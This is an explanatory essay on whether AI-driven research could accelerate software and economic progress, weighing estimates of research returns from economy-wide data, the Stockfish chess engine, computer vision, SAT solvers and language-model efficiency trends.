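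The blog Nintil tested the chip result by changing which firms to count. Intel's spending dominates the data, although AMD had recently improved its processors far more per dollar of research, so the result might only reflect Intel becoming worse at research. Nintil therefore looked only at TSMC and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment, leaving out chip designers. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold after adjusting for wages, and adjusting for consumer prices instead made little difference. Nintil had expected problems with the choice of firms and the wage adjustment, but concluded that the result stands. It doubted the interpretation, though. Steady progress has come from growing effort throughout the record, so models that expect constant effort to be enough may be wrong, and science may be no less healthy than it was.

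Guzey and colleagues reject TFP altogether as a measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that TFP also rises when workers and capital move to better uses, and that their input leaves out research done abroad. They do not think reasonable corrections would reverse the decline, but they could easily change r. For instance, if foreign research that benefited the United States grew faster than American research, the true r is lower than 0.32.

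The value of r also depends on how productivity is measured. TFP multiplies the output of workers and machines together, but some models treat technology as multiplying the output of workers only. If machines account for a third of production, the worker-only measure grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, and r rises from 0.32 to 0.48 with no change in the underlying facts. A forecast therefore has to use an r based on the same definition of technology as the forecast itself.

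Epoch AI also found that the statistical link between measured research and measured productivity growth is weak. This may be because research effort has risen decade after decade, while TFP growth has drifted down overall, with a temporary recovery in the 1990s. Many values of r fit this record about equally well, so neither 0.32 nor 0.25 is precise, but the true value would have to be at least three times as high as these estimates to reach 1.

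The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that counting researchers overstates the growth of research effort. As research employs a larger share of the population, the newest researchers are on average less able than those already there. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment, which divides by graduate pay, already corrects for part of this. But Bloom and colleagues note that if colleges now admit less talented students than before, graduate pay has risen too slowly, and dividing by it overstates the growth of research effort. They got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead.

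Any remaining dilution would make the historical r too low for forecasting AI, because the millionth copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first. If falling ability accounted for a quarter of the measured growth in research effort, r would be 0.43 instead of 0.32.

These disputes are more about how to interpret the data than about the data themselves. An essay published by the OECD that reviewed the responses to Bloom and colleagues found considerable agreement that steady percentage gains have usually taken more and more research.

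### How growth can accelerate when r is below 1

An r of 0.32 would rule out a software intelligence explosion if it applied to AI software. Growth in the whole economy could still accelerate, because an economy can also reinvest its output in more machines, more laboratories and, if AI can do people's work, more workers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give the condition for this. Let X be all the inputs that people can increase by investing, and let d be the returns to scale on X, meaning the number of times output doubles when X doubles and technology stays the same. Their argument has four steps.

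1. Output is Y = A × X^d.
2. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of output, X grows at a rate proportional to Y/X, which equals A × X^(d − 1).
3. If a fixed share of X goes into research, each doubling of X eventually produces r doublings of A, so A grows in line with X^r.
4. Substituting this for A, the growth rate of X is proportional to X^(r + d − 1).

The growth rate therefore rises as the economy expands if r + d is above 1. Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^d directly and by a further 2^r through better technology. If output more than doubles, the next doubling of inputs takes less time. The earlier condition, that r + α exceed 1, is the special case where capital is the only input that investment can increase.

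Today capital is almost the only such input, because firms cannot manufacture workers. If capital accounts for a third of production, r + d is about 0.65 and growth does not accelerate. If AI systems and robots could do all human work, firms could build their labour too. Doubling every factory, laboratory and worker should then roughly double output, which puts d near 1 and r + d near 1.32. Land and natural resources would still be fixed, and if they accounted for a tenth of production, r + d would be 1.22. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as d is above 0.68.

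History offers some support. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, world output grew at an increasing rate over the past 10,000 years for as long as higher output led to larger populations. In the late nineteenth century, higher income stopped leading to larger populations in richer countries, and their economic growth settled at a steady rate. AI workers would let an economy turn extra output into more labour again.

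Growth can still be slow after the threshold is passed. If r + d is 1.22 and technology keeps pace with research, each doubling of the economy's inputs takes 14 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took 20 years, the second would still take about 17. A rapid take-off would also require AI workers to be cheap and quick to build. If humans still had to do some essential task, labour would not be fully expandable and d would be lower.

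### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI-driven research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They use the economy-wide evidence in their projection, setting λ to 3/4 and β to 2.4 in the Jones equation. This gives an r of 0.31, nearly the same as before, because lowering λ proportionally lowers the β that fits the historical data.

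Because r is so low, the projection depends on a very large increase in research. The table shows the equation's results with these constants, assuming that TFP initially grows by 1.5 per cent a year.

| Research effort each year | Rise in effort over ten years | Rise in TFP | Equivalent years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 4.9% | 1.6-fold | 1.16-fold | 10 |
| Doubles | 1,000-fold | 3-fold | 72 |
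| Triples | 59,000-fold | 8.4-fold | 142 |
| Grows tenfold | 10 billion-fold | 270-fold | 370 |

Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 2.4-fold a year, or 5,500-fold in total. An immediate 460-fold increase, held for ten years, would have the same effect. No country could hire that many scientists, but the number of AI systems doing research could rise this fast if computing power and software efficiency both kept growing quickly.

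The estimate of r matters less than the growth rate of research effort. Raising β to 3, which lowers r to 0.25, reduces the 72 years in the second row to 62. Tripling research effort each year instead of doubling it makes a difference of 70 years.

This result depends on the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to AI labour. If research instead depended equally on AI labour and on laboratories and equipment, and the laboratories and equipment did not grow, tripling AI labour each year would raise research effort only 1.7-fold a year. The decade would then bring 51 years of progress instead of 142, which is still five times the normal pace.

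## Chess engines: the software case with the best records

The best records of software progress come from Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers write and test in public. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to its estimate for Stockfish than to its estimates for other software.

Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have tested changes on a shared system called Fishtest. Anyone can propose a change, and volunteers lend their computers to play the changed version against the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires a separate test for each idea. Most changes must pass first in quick games, where each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and then in games with six times as much time. Testing one small simplification of the code took 38,008 quick games and 91,232 longer ones.

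Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how the system decides between two hypotheses, such as "this change helps" and "this change does not help". It keeps checking the results and stops once they clearly favour one hypothesis, instead of fixing the number of games in advance. Because the server publishes the results, Erdil and colleagues could use the number of tests completed each day as the research input, I. For output, they had 255 data points on the engine's strength.

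### From Elo points to computing time

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match, so a player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64 per cent. Since each doubling of computing power adds a roughly fixed number of points, Erdil and colleagues converted Elo gains into the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement:

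efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

Under this formula, doubling computing power adds 99 points. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor, according to the Stockfish team. A 44-point gain is equivalent to running the old version on a computer 1.36 times as fast.

The constant is consistent with *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the project's wiki, where making the program 1 per cent faster adds 1.43 points in the longer games. Fishtest's rules also treat speed and skill as interchangeable, since a complicated change that only makes the program faster has to pass the same tests as one that makes it choose better moves.

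### Fitting the Jones equation

With this much data, researchers can estimate β (how quickly progress gets harder) and λ (how much extra research speeds it up) separately. The simplest way is to take logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation, which turns it into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log I + noise

Linear regression then finds the values of θ, β and λ that best fit the record. Calculating each growth rate requires two measurements of A. The regression needs at least three growth rates, or four if it includes a simple noise term, and a reliable estimate takes many more.

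Regression fails if A stands still or falls, because its growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. Longer intervals would smooth out the dips, but the method needs short ones so that research input stays roughly constant within each. Regression also works poorly when A and I rise together, because it cannot separate their effects on the growth rate. In the data for the whole US economy, the correlation between them is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, at that correlation, 67 years of data provide about as much information on β and λ as 3 independent observations would. Stockfish's test count is much less closely correlated with its efficiency.

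For Stockfish they used maximum likelihood instead. This method adds chance to the equation and finds the constants that make the observed record most probable. It can handle small declines, but the answer depends on what kind of chance the researchers assume. They assume that doubling the effective research done in a month produces two months' worth of progress and of good and bad luck.

Part of the luck in Stockfish's record is a large jump in 2020, when the developers replaced the hand-written rules for judging positions with a small neural network, a method known as NNUE. In the very fast games listed in *Useful data*, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11. The four releases before Stockfish 12 gained between 32 and 96 points each.

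If random variation followed a bell curve, a jump that large would be almost impossible, and forcing the model to fit it could distort β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that allows occasional large jumps upwards. Even then, jumps like the one in 2020 were uncommon when they simulated the fitted model. They got these results:

| Constant | Best estimate | Standard error |
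|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent, while each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 28 per cent. The estimate of r is clearly above 0 but only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data cannot rule out the accelerating case.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the tests mattered at all by comparing their model with one in which λ is zero, so that progress doesn't depend on research. If λ were zero, evidence this strong for an effect would turn up only about 4 times in 1,000. They then fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the record and used them to predict the rest. The model with research input assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that the other model did, a modest advantage. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off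 so that the 2020 jump fell in the earlier part, because otherwise the comparison would mostly have shown which model happened to predict that jump better.

### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and well above the threshold for acceleration.

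The reason is that tests add up. Integrating the Jones equation from a starting time 0 to a later time t gives:

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = β × θ × (the sum of I^λ over the period)

The sum on the right grows with every test, but dividing the growth rates attributes all the improvement to the *increase* in testing. The error is small when λ is large, because the most recent and busiest period then dominates the sum. Here λ is only 0.39, so early tests count for nearly as much as later ones.

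The table shows the size of the error on an idealised version of Stockfish's record, without noise or the 2020 jump. The idealised record uses the fitted β and λ, has testing grow by 23 per cent a year, and sets θ so that efficiency grows by an average of 55 per cent a year over the first ten years. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Years since the start | Yearly growth of efficiency | Divided by growth of tests |
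|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 30% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 22% | 0.96 |

The true r is 0.825 in every row. The ratio approaches this value only as efficiency growth settles towards its long-run rate of 19 per cent a year, which takes decades. A young field whose research effort has grown only moderately can therefore look far more productive than it will turn out to be.

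### How much depends on the conversion from Elo

The fitted r has its own weakness because A comes from a formula. *Useful data* recommends the rule of 1.43 points per 1 per cent only for speed-ups below about 5 per cent, and larger comparisons give different answers. In the longer games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14, which the formula converts into a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency. But Stockfish 14 still lost by 46 points when it had eight times as long to think, and it would need about 16 times as long to draw level. In the quick games, it needed about six times as long to draw level.

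The Elo gap also depends on the openings used. The 164-point gap comes from openings that favour one side. When the same two versions played from more balanced openings, the gap was only 72 points, because 62 per cent of the paired games ended level, compared with 15 per cent from the one-sided openings. With a 72-point gap, the formula would give a gain of only 1.6-fold. Comparing thinking times largely avoids this problem, because the comparison is made at the point where the two versions are equally strong.

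Thinking time has also become less valuable as the engine has improved. In very fast games, a 20 per cent difference in thinking time was worth 38 Elo points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15. Each point gained by a recent version is therefore equivalent to more computing power than a point gained earlier. A fixed conversion from Elo to computing power undervalues recent gains relative to earlier ones, and so exaggerates how quickly research got harder.

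The effect on r could be large. The formula's 3.1-fold gain is about 1.65 doublings, compared with 2.6 for the 6-fold gain in the quick games and 4 for the 16-fold gain in the longer ones. If the formula had understated all of Stockfish's progress to the same degree, r would be about 1.3 based on the quick games or 2.0 based on the longer ones. One pair of versions can't establish a correction for the whole record, but it does show that the standard error of 0.15, which leaves out any error in the conversion, greatly understates the uncertainty about whether r is above 1.

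### What a test measures

A Fishtest run combines a programmer's idea with a large amount of computing. *Stockfish Progression*, an undated personal web page, credits more than 900 developers and testers with over 600 years of processor time and ideas for over 15,000 tests, which is about two weeks of processor time per test. According to the Stockfish team, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores by the release of Stockfish 16. The estimate of λ therefore describes what happens when ideas and computing grow together, and the test count cannot separate their contributions.

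Tests also differ in size. Fishtest stops a test early when the change is clearly good or bad and runs it much longer when the result is close, so the same number of tests can represent very different amounts of work.

Because volunteers supply both the ideas and the computers, progress may also affect the amount of research. A breakthrough such as NNUE could attract more people and give them more ideas to try. Testing and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests added little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. Erdil and colleagues warn that the bias could go either way, depending on how people respond to a promising field. Economists usually correct for this bias by finding something that changes research effort without affecting progress in any other way, but the team found nothing suitable.

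Some of the research behind Stockfish happened elsewhere. Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. The Stockfish team also calls open data from Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine, essential for training its networks. For Stockfish 19, the developers used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Counting Fishtest runs leaves out this work. If these outside contributions grew faster than the number of tests, the true r is lower than the estimate, whereas the correction for Elo raises it.

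### Using the figure for AI research

Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines. Stockfish's A does at least measure the kind of efficiency that the r = 1 threshold applies to, which is how much computing a program needs to run at a given level of performance.

Even if the estimate carried over exactly, the slowdown would be gradual. If AI systems did all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(0.476 − 0.392), or 1.06, times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about 13 years. With the same λ and an r two standard errors higher (about 1.13), ten doublings would take a little under nine years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart during the first few doublings.

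Stockfish has no such feedback, because a stronger chess engine does not write better code for its developers. Its record shows how quickly people ran into harder problems, and the forecast has to assume that AI researchers would face the same curve. Chess also has an unusually clear goal. A developer can test a few lines of code over thousands of games, whereas an idea for training a large AI model may need an expensive experiment and may work at one scale but not another.

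The computing used for tests also limits the comparison. If AI programmers took over Stockfish and wrote a hundred times as many changes, they could not test them all on the same number of computers. A more efficient engine would not free up much capacity either, because Fishtest sets the length of its games in seconds, and the engine would use the same time to play better chess. The AI programmers could still make faster progress by choosing more promising ideas to test, but that improvement would not show up in a count of tests. Epoch AI sees a similar risk for AI research, where software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms.

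## Computer vision, reinforcement learning and mathematical solvers

Few kinds of software have records as detailed as Stockfish's. Usually researchers know only an average rate of improvement, such as "efficiency doubled every two years for two decades". Erdil and colleagues used such limited data to estimate r for four fields. Computer vision programs identify what is in an image. Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error from rewards. SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. Linear programming solvers find the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses.

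### Estimating r from a single growth rate

One growth rate isn't enough to determine the three constants in the Jones equation, let alone a fourth for random variation, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior, an estimate of how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updated it with one observation per field, the total gain in efficiency.

They gave both β and λ a vague prior with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. Since r is λ divided by β, its prior median was also 1, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.027 to 37.5.

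They measured research input by counting the different people who published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors doubled about 9 times. If r were 0.1, that growth in authors would support less than one doubling of efficiency in the long run, so 13 would require an extraordinarily fast start. If r were 10, it would support about 90, so 13 would require an extremely slow start. The update makes both values much less plausible and favours values near 1.45, the simple ratio of efficiency doublings to author doublings.

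The table shows the results. The doubling times for authors follow from the paper's efficiency figures and its simple ratios.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | r by simple division | Median r after the update | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
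| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

In proportional terms, the interval is narrowest for vision, where its upper end is about 3 times its lower end, and widest for linear programming, where the ratio is about 13. The starting conditions matter less over many doublings, and efficiency doubled most often in vision and only about three times in linear programming. The update constrains β and λ individually much less. For vision, β could be anywhere from 0.22 to 4.05.

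The choice of prior still affects the results. Erdil and colleagues centred the prior for each field's initial pace on the rate that steady growth would produce. They warn that when actual progress is much slower than that rate, the method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r. They had only one observation per field, so they could not test whether the Jones equation fits.

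Epoch AI's summary of the paper says that all four medians are above 1 but that none of the results is statistically significant. The second claim is right for three of the fields but conflicts with the paper's result for SAT solvers, where the 90 per cent interval starts at 1.28. The model therefore gives a probability of more than 95 per cent that r is above 1 in that field. A 95 per cent interval might still include 1, but Erdil and colleagues did not report one.

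The SAT result also has the weakest output data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the abstract of a 2020 paper by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, which concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Hardware performance doubles roughly every two years under Moore's law, so Erdil and colleagues assumed the same rate for the solvers.

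### Two measures of progress in computer vision

The vision estimate depends on how one measures progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it directly in 2020. They rebuilt well-known programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and measured how much computing each needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They found that this amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

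In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model that predicts a program's accuracy from the resources used to train it and separates out the contribution of better algorithms. Their central estimate, shown in the table, was that efficiency doubled every nine months.

A fixed target measures savings only at AlexNet's level of accuracy, so it would miss improvements that mainly help larger, more accurate programs. The fitted model covers a range of accuracies, but it relies on simplifying assumptions to reduce them to one number.

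With the number of authors doubling every 13 months, the nine-month figure gives an r of 1.45 and the 16-month figure gives 0.82, close to the Stockfish estimate. If AI systems did all the research on fixed hardware, with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that took a year, ten doublings would take about four and a half years at the higher r and 22 years at the lower one.

The two measures are statistically consistent, because Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16. But dividing by the ends of that interval gives values of r from 3.3 down to 0.5, a wider range than the published interval of 0.82 to 2.42. The published interval is too narrow because the Bayesian calculation treats the nine-month doubling time as exact.

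### Who counts as a vision researcher?

A 13-month doubling time means the number of authors grew almost 600-fold in ten years. Erdil and colleagues counted only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind AlexNet. Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, so much of this growth probably came from existing vision researchers who switched to it. A count of everyone working on vision would have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

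Shulman had used slower input growth in his 2023 interview with Patel. He discussed *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, an earlier study by Tamay Besiroglu that applied the method of Bloom and colleagues to machine learning. Shulman said that papers, citations and company employment suggested the workforce behind software advances was doubling every several years. He compared this with efficiency, which he said was doubling in less than a year, based mainly on ImageNet.

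The next table compares the OpenAlex count with a workforce that doubles every three years, as an illustration of Shulman's "several years".

| Efficiency doubles every | r if researchers double every 13 months | r if researchers double every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.45 | 4.0 |
| 16 months | 0.82 | 2.25 |

The choice of which researchers to count changes r more than the choice of output measure does. Only the combination of the fastest-growing workforce and the slower measure of progress puts r below 1.

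Counting authors has other problems, whichever group one chooses. A student who helps with one paper counts as much as someone who works on the subject full time. The count also leaves out computing power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the kind of network used in AlexNet, attributed its victory to very efficient code for graphics chips. The code let a small team train a model in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying variations. If computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of authors, counting only authors makes the estimate of r too high. Shulman similarly told Patel that some apparent software gains come from running larger models and would have been impossible without the extra chips.

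The count could also make r too low for a forecast about AI. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human researchers in AI have to master more and more existing work before they can contribute, which reduces what each person can achieve. An AI system that could absorb the literature almost instantly would not face that constraint, so progress would get harder more slowly for AI systems doing the research than it did for people.

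### Checking the SAT estimate against older data

MIRI commissioned a survey of software progress ten years before Shulman's interview. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation software and machine learning. Grace found that in many of these areas better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. She could not estimate r because she had little data on inputs. Even when a chess program had a single author, she could not tell how much time that person spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other people.

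The survey's findings on machine learning are now mainly of historical interest. Grace reported "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, though some vision tasks had recently sped up. She was writing a year after AlexNet's victory, when both ImageNet measures begin. AI Impacts, a research group that hosts a summary of her findings, cautions that they do not cover developments after 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster by 2017.

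Grace's SAT data are still useful because they come from actual tests. She compared the best times on problems that appeared in two consecutive solver competitions, using the competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. The table below converts her results for industrial and hand-made problems into r, using the 8.3-year doubling time for authors.

| Problems compared | Yearly fall in solving time | Time for speed to double | r |
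|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2007–2009 | 13% | 5.0 years | 1.7 |
| All, 2009–2011 | 36% | 1.6 years | 5.4 |
| All, both periods | 19% | 3.3 years | 2.5 |
| First solved in under 1 second | 9% | 7.3 years | 1.1 |
| First solved in 1 to 100 seconds | 14% | 4.6 years | 1.8 |
| First solved in over 100 seconds | 24% | 2.5 years | 3.3 |

For the same solvers and researchers, r is 1.1 on easy problems and 3.3 on hard ones. Newer processors explain part of the large jump after 2009, though Grace doubted that they explained most of it. In her summary, which also covers randomly generated problems, she put the gain at 5 to 15 per cent a year, depending on the type of problem. A gain of 5 per cent a year would make r about 0.6.

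Grace's figures are a poor basis for a new estimate of r, because they cover only a few years and, as she noted, her way of averaging understates progress. But most of them show slower progress than the assumed doubling every two years, and some show progress slow enough to bring r close to 1 or below it. So the one interval that excludes 1 depends on an assumed rate of progress that the competition results only partly support.

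Solvers for closely related optimisation problems can improve at very different rates. Linear programming solvers became nine times as fast in 20 years, according to the figures that Erdil and colleagues used. Grace found that some solvers for mixed integer programming, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers, had doubled in speed every year. With the same growth in authors, that rate would give an r of 9.5 instead of 1.5. Grace warned that mixed integer programming had attracted attention partly because its solvers had improved so fast, so it is probably not typical. She trusted competitions more, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

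### Which kind of efficiency matters for the threshold?

The r = 1 threshold applies to how efficiently a program *runs*. The SAT and linear programming figures measure running time, which is the relevant kind of efficiency, but these solvers work very differently from AI systems.

The vision figures measure the compute needed to *train* a program to a given accuracy. A new technique that halves this amount may not reduce the compute needed to run the finished program, in which case a laboratory could not run any more copies of it. If the saving comes from a smaller network that is just as accurate, running the program takes less compute too.

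The reinforcement learning figures measure how many trials a system needs to learn a task. A system may need fewer trials because it does more computation after each one, so it could become more efficient by this measure and still cost more to train and run. That makes the reinforcement learning estimate the hardest to relate to the threshold.

More efficient training can still speed up research indirectly. Shulman told Patel that a laboratory could gain more by using some of its computing to train larger AI systems than by only running extra copies of the existing ones. A training improvement would then make the AI researchers better instead of more numerous. Forethought's later forecast adjusts r for gains in capability, but accuracy on ImageNet doesn't directly measure how much more research a better-trained system could do.

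## Language models: progress and research inputs at AI laboratories

AI laboratories already use large language models to help with research, so the r of these models matters more to a forecast of AI-driven progress than the r of chess engines or image classifiers. It is also harder to estimate, because outsiders know little about the computing behind models released since 2024 and laboratories do not publish how they divide their research budgets. Estimates of r range from about 0.4 to more than 2, depending on which of the available figures one uses.

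### Measuring efficiency from published models

A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers use formulas called scaling laws to describe how loss falls as developers train larger models on more text. If a newer model reaches a given loss with less computing than older methods needed, the improvement must come from better algorithms or better data.

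Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the saving from published results. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with the details they needed. They started from this scaling law:

loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and a, b, p and q are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues assumed that a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, so that a later model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so adding the growth rates for N and D gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

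They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x, and the interval runs from 1.8x to 5.3x. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Versions that let p and q vary did almost as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell from the data whether progress had also changed how strongly models benefit from size.

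*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this method to the way economists calculate total factor productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Such a remainder can include things other than new algorithms, and later work on language models suggests that it does.

### From 3x to 60x a year

Several other estimates are close to 3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two alongside the result from Ho and colleagues. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. *Price of Progress* took the fall in the price of using open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about 3x. That figure concerns the cost of running a model, which determines how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can support, while most other estimates for language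 models concern the cost of training one.

Higher figures usually cover more of the work that goes into a model. In their 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then improve the model in other ways, such as having it practise on problems with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and others of 3.5x a year for all stages combined. They also cite a figure of 10x a year from Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

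Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show why the period matters as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and a co-author that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that gain arrived within a year, it would count as 10x for that year, but only as 1.26x a year when averaged over a decade. Reasoning also uses more compute per answer, so a forecaster who counts the whole tenfold gain as extra AI workers would overstate how many the same chips could run.

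The highest estimates measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached their level of capability with the least training compute. With post-training included, the required compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, its author said that this range was the method's result and gave 20× as an overall estimate.

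Catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows that the target is reachable and can train on text written by stronger models, which the first developer to reach it could not do. The trend line also runs through only the most efficient models, whereas Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to models of every quality. Catch-up figures are useful for estimating how soon a capability will spread to smaller developers, but using them to estimate r would attribute some of the leader's work to the follower's researchers.

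### Gains that grow with scale

The work of Ho and colleagues implied that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind this increase. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much more computing the models needed when each was left out. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings, because some of their effects partly overlapped.

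The team then added rough estimates from other papers of the gains from better data and from design changes they had not tested. This brought the total to about 76-fold, or 1.5x a year, leaving a 290-fold gap unexplained.

Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. The LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, was the standard language model until 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. With the study's fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

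They extended these trends to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352-fold.
- A better rule for dividing computing between model size and training text accounts for 3.7-fold. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they used, a mistake that becomes more costly as training runs grow.
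- Improvements that help equally at every size account for 2.6-fold.

The total comes to 2.1x a year, although Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same research, give 2.5x for frontier models. Either way, developers with the biggest computers gained much more than those with small ones.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters and a typical notable model of 2023 used tens of thousands of times more computing. The total would fall from 3,360-fold to 485-fold (1.8x a year) if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and rise to 35,860-fold (2.6x a year) if it were a quarter larger. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers.

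Separate evidence supports the lower rate at small scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the records of a public contest in which entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Entrants must all use the same data and eight chips, and they document every record. The results were consistent with efficiency growing 1.61x a year from 2019 to 2026. Gundlach's earlier experiments implied 1.58x for models of roughly this size, a match he called "suspiciously close". Allowing for better training data raised his figure to about 2.2x. Cunningham and colleagues give a faster rate of 2.5x a year, based on a 700-fold drop in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss over the same years. The contest's record holders have tuned their programs to one task, and some of their tricks probably would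 not work on larger models.

### Why one efficiency number can mislead

If a laboratory trained a new model every year with the same modern Transformer recipe and only made the training run larger, its algorithms would not improve. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. There would be no apparent growth if the comparison were with a plain Transformer.

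An input-output curve that uses the LSTM as its reference therefore counts gains from buying more chips as gains from research. This matters most in the fixed-hardware case, because once the stock of chips stops growing, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM stops widening and that part of the historical trend ends.

Progress on fixed hardware could be faster than the small-model rate of 1.5x a year, because the leading laboratories already have very large computers and would immediately get the full benefit of a new algorithm that works best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have larger ones each year. If AI researchers had a fixed amount of computing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. But Cunningham and colleagues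 describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Capabilities would stop improving at that limit, however many AI researchers were at work.

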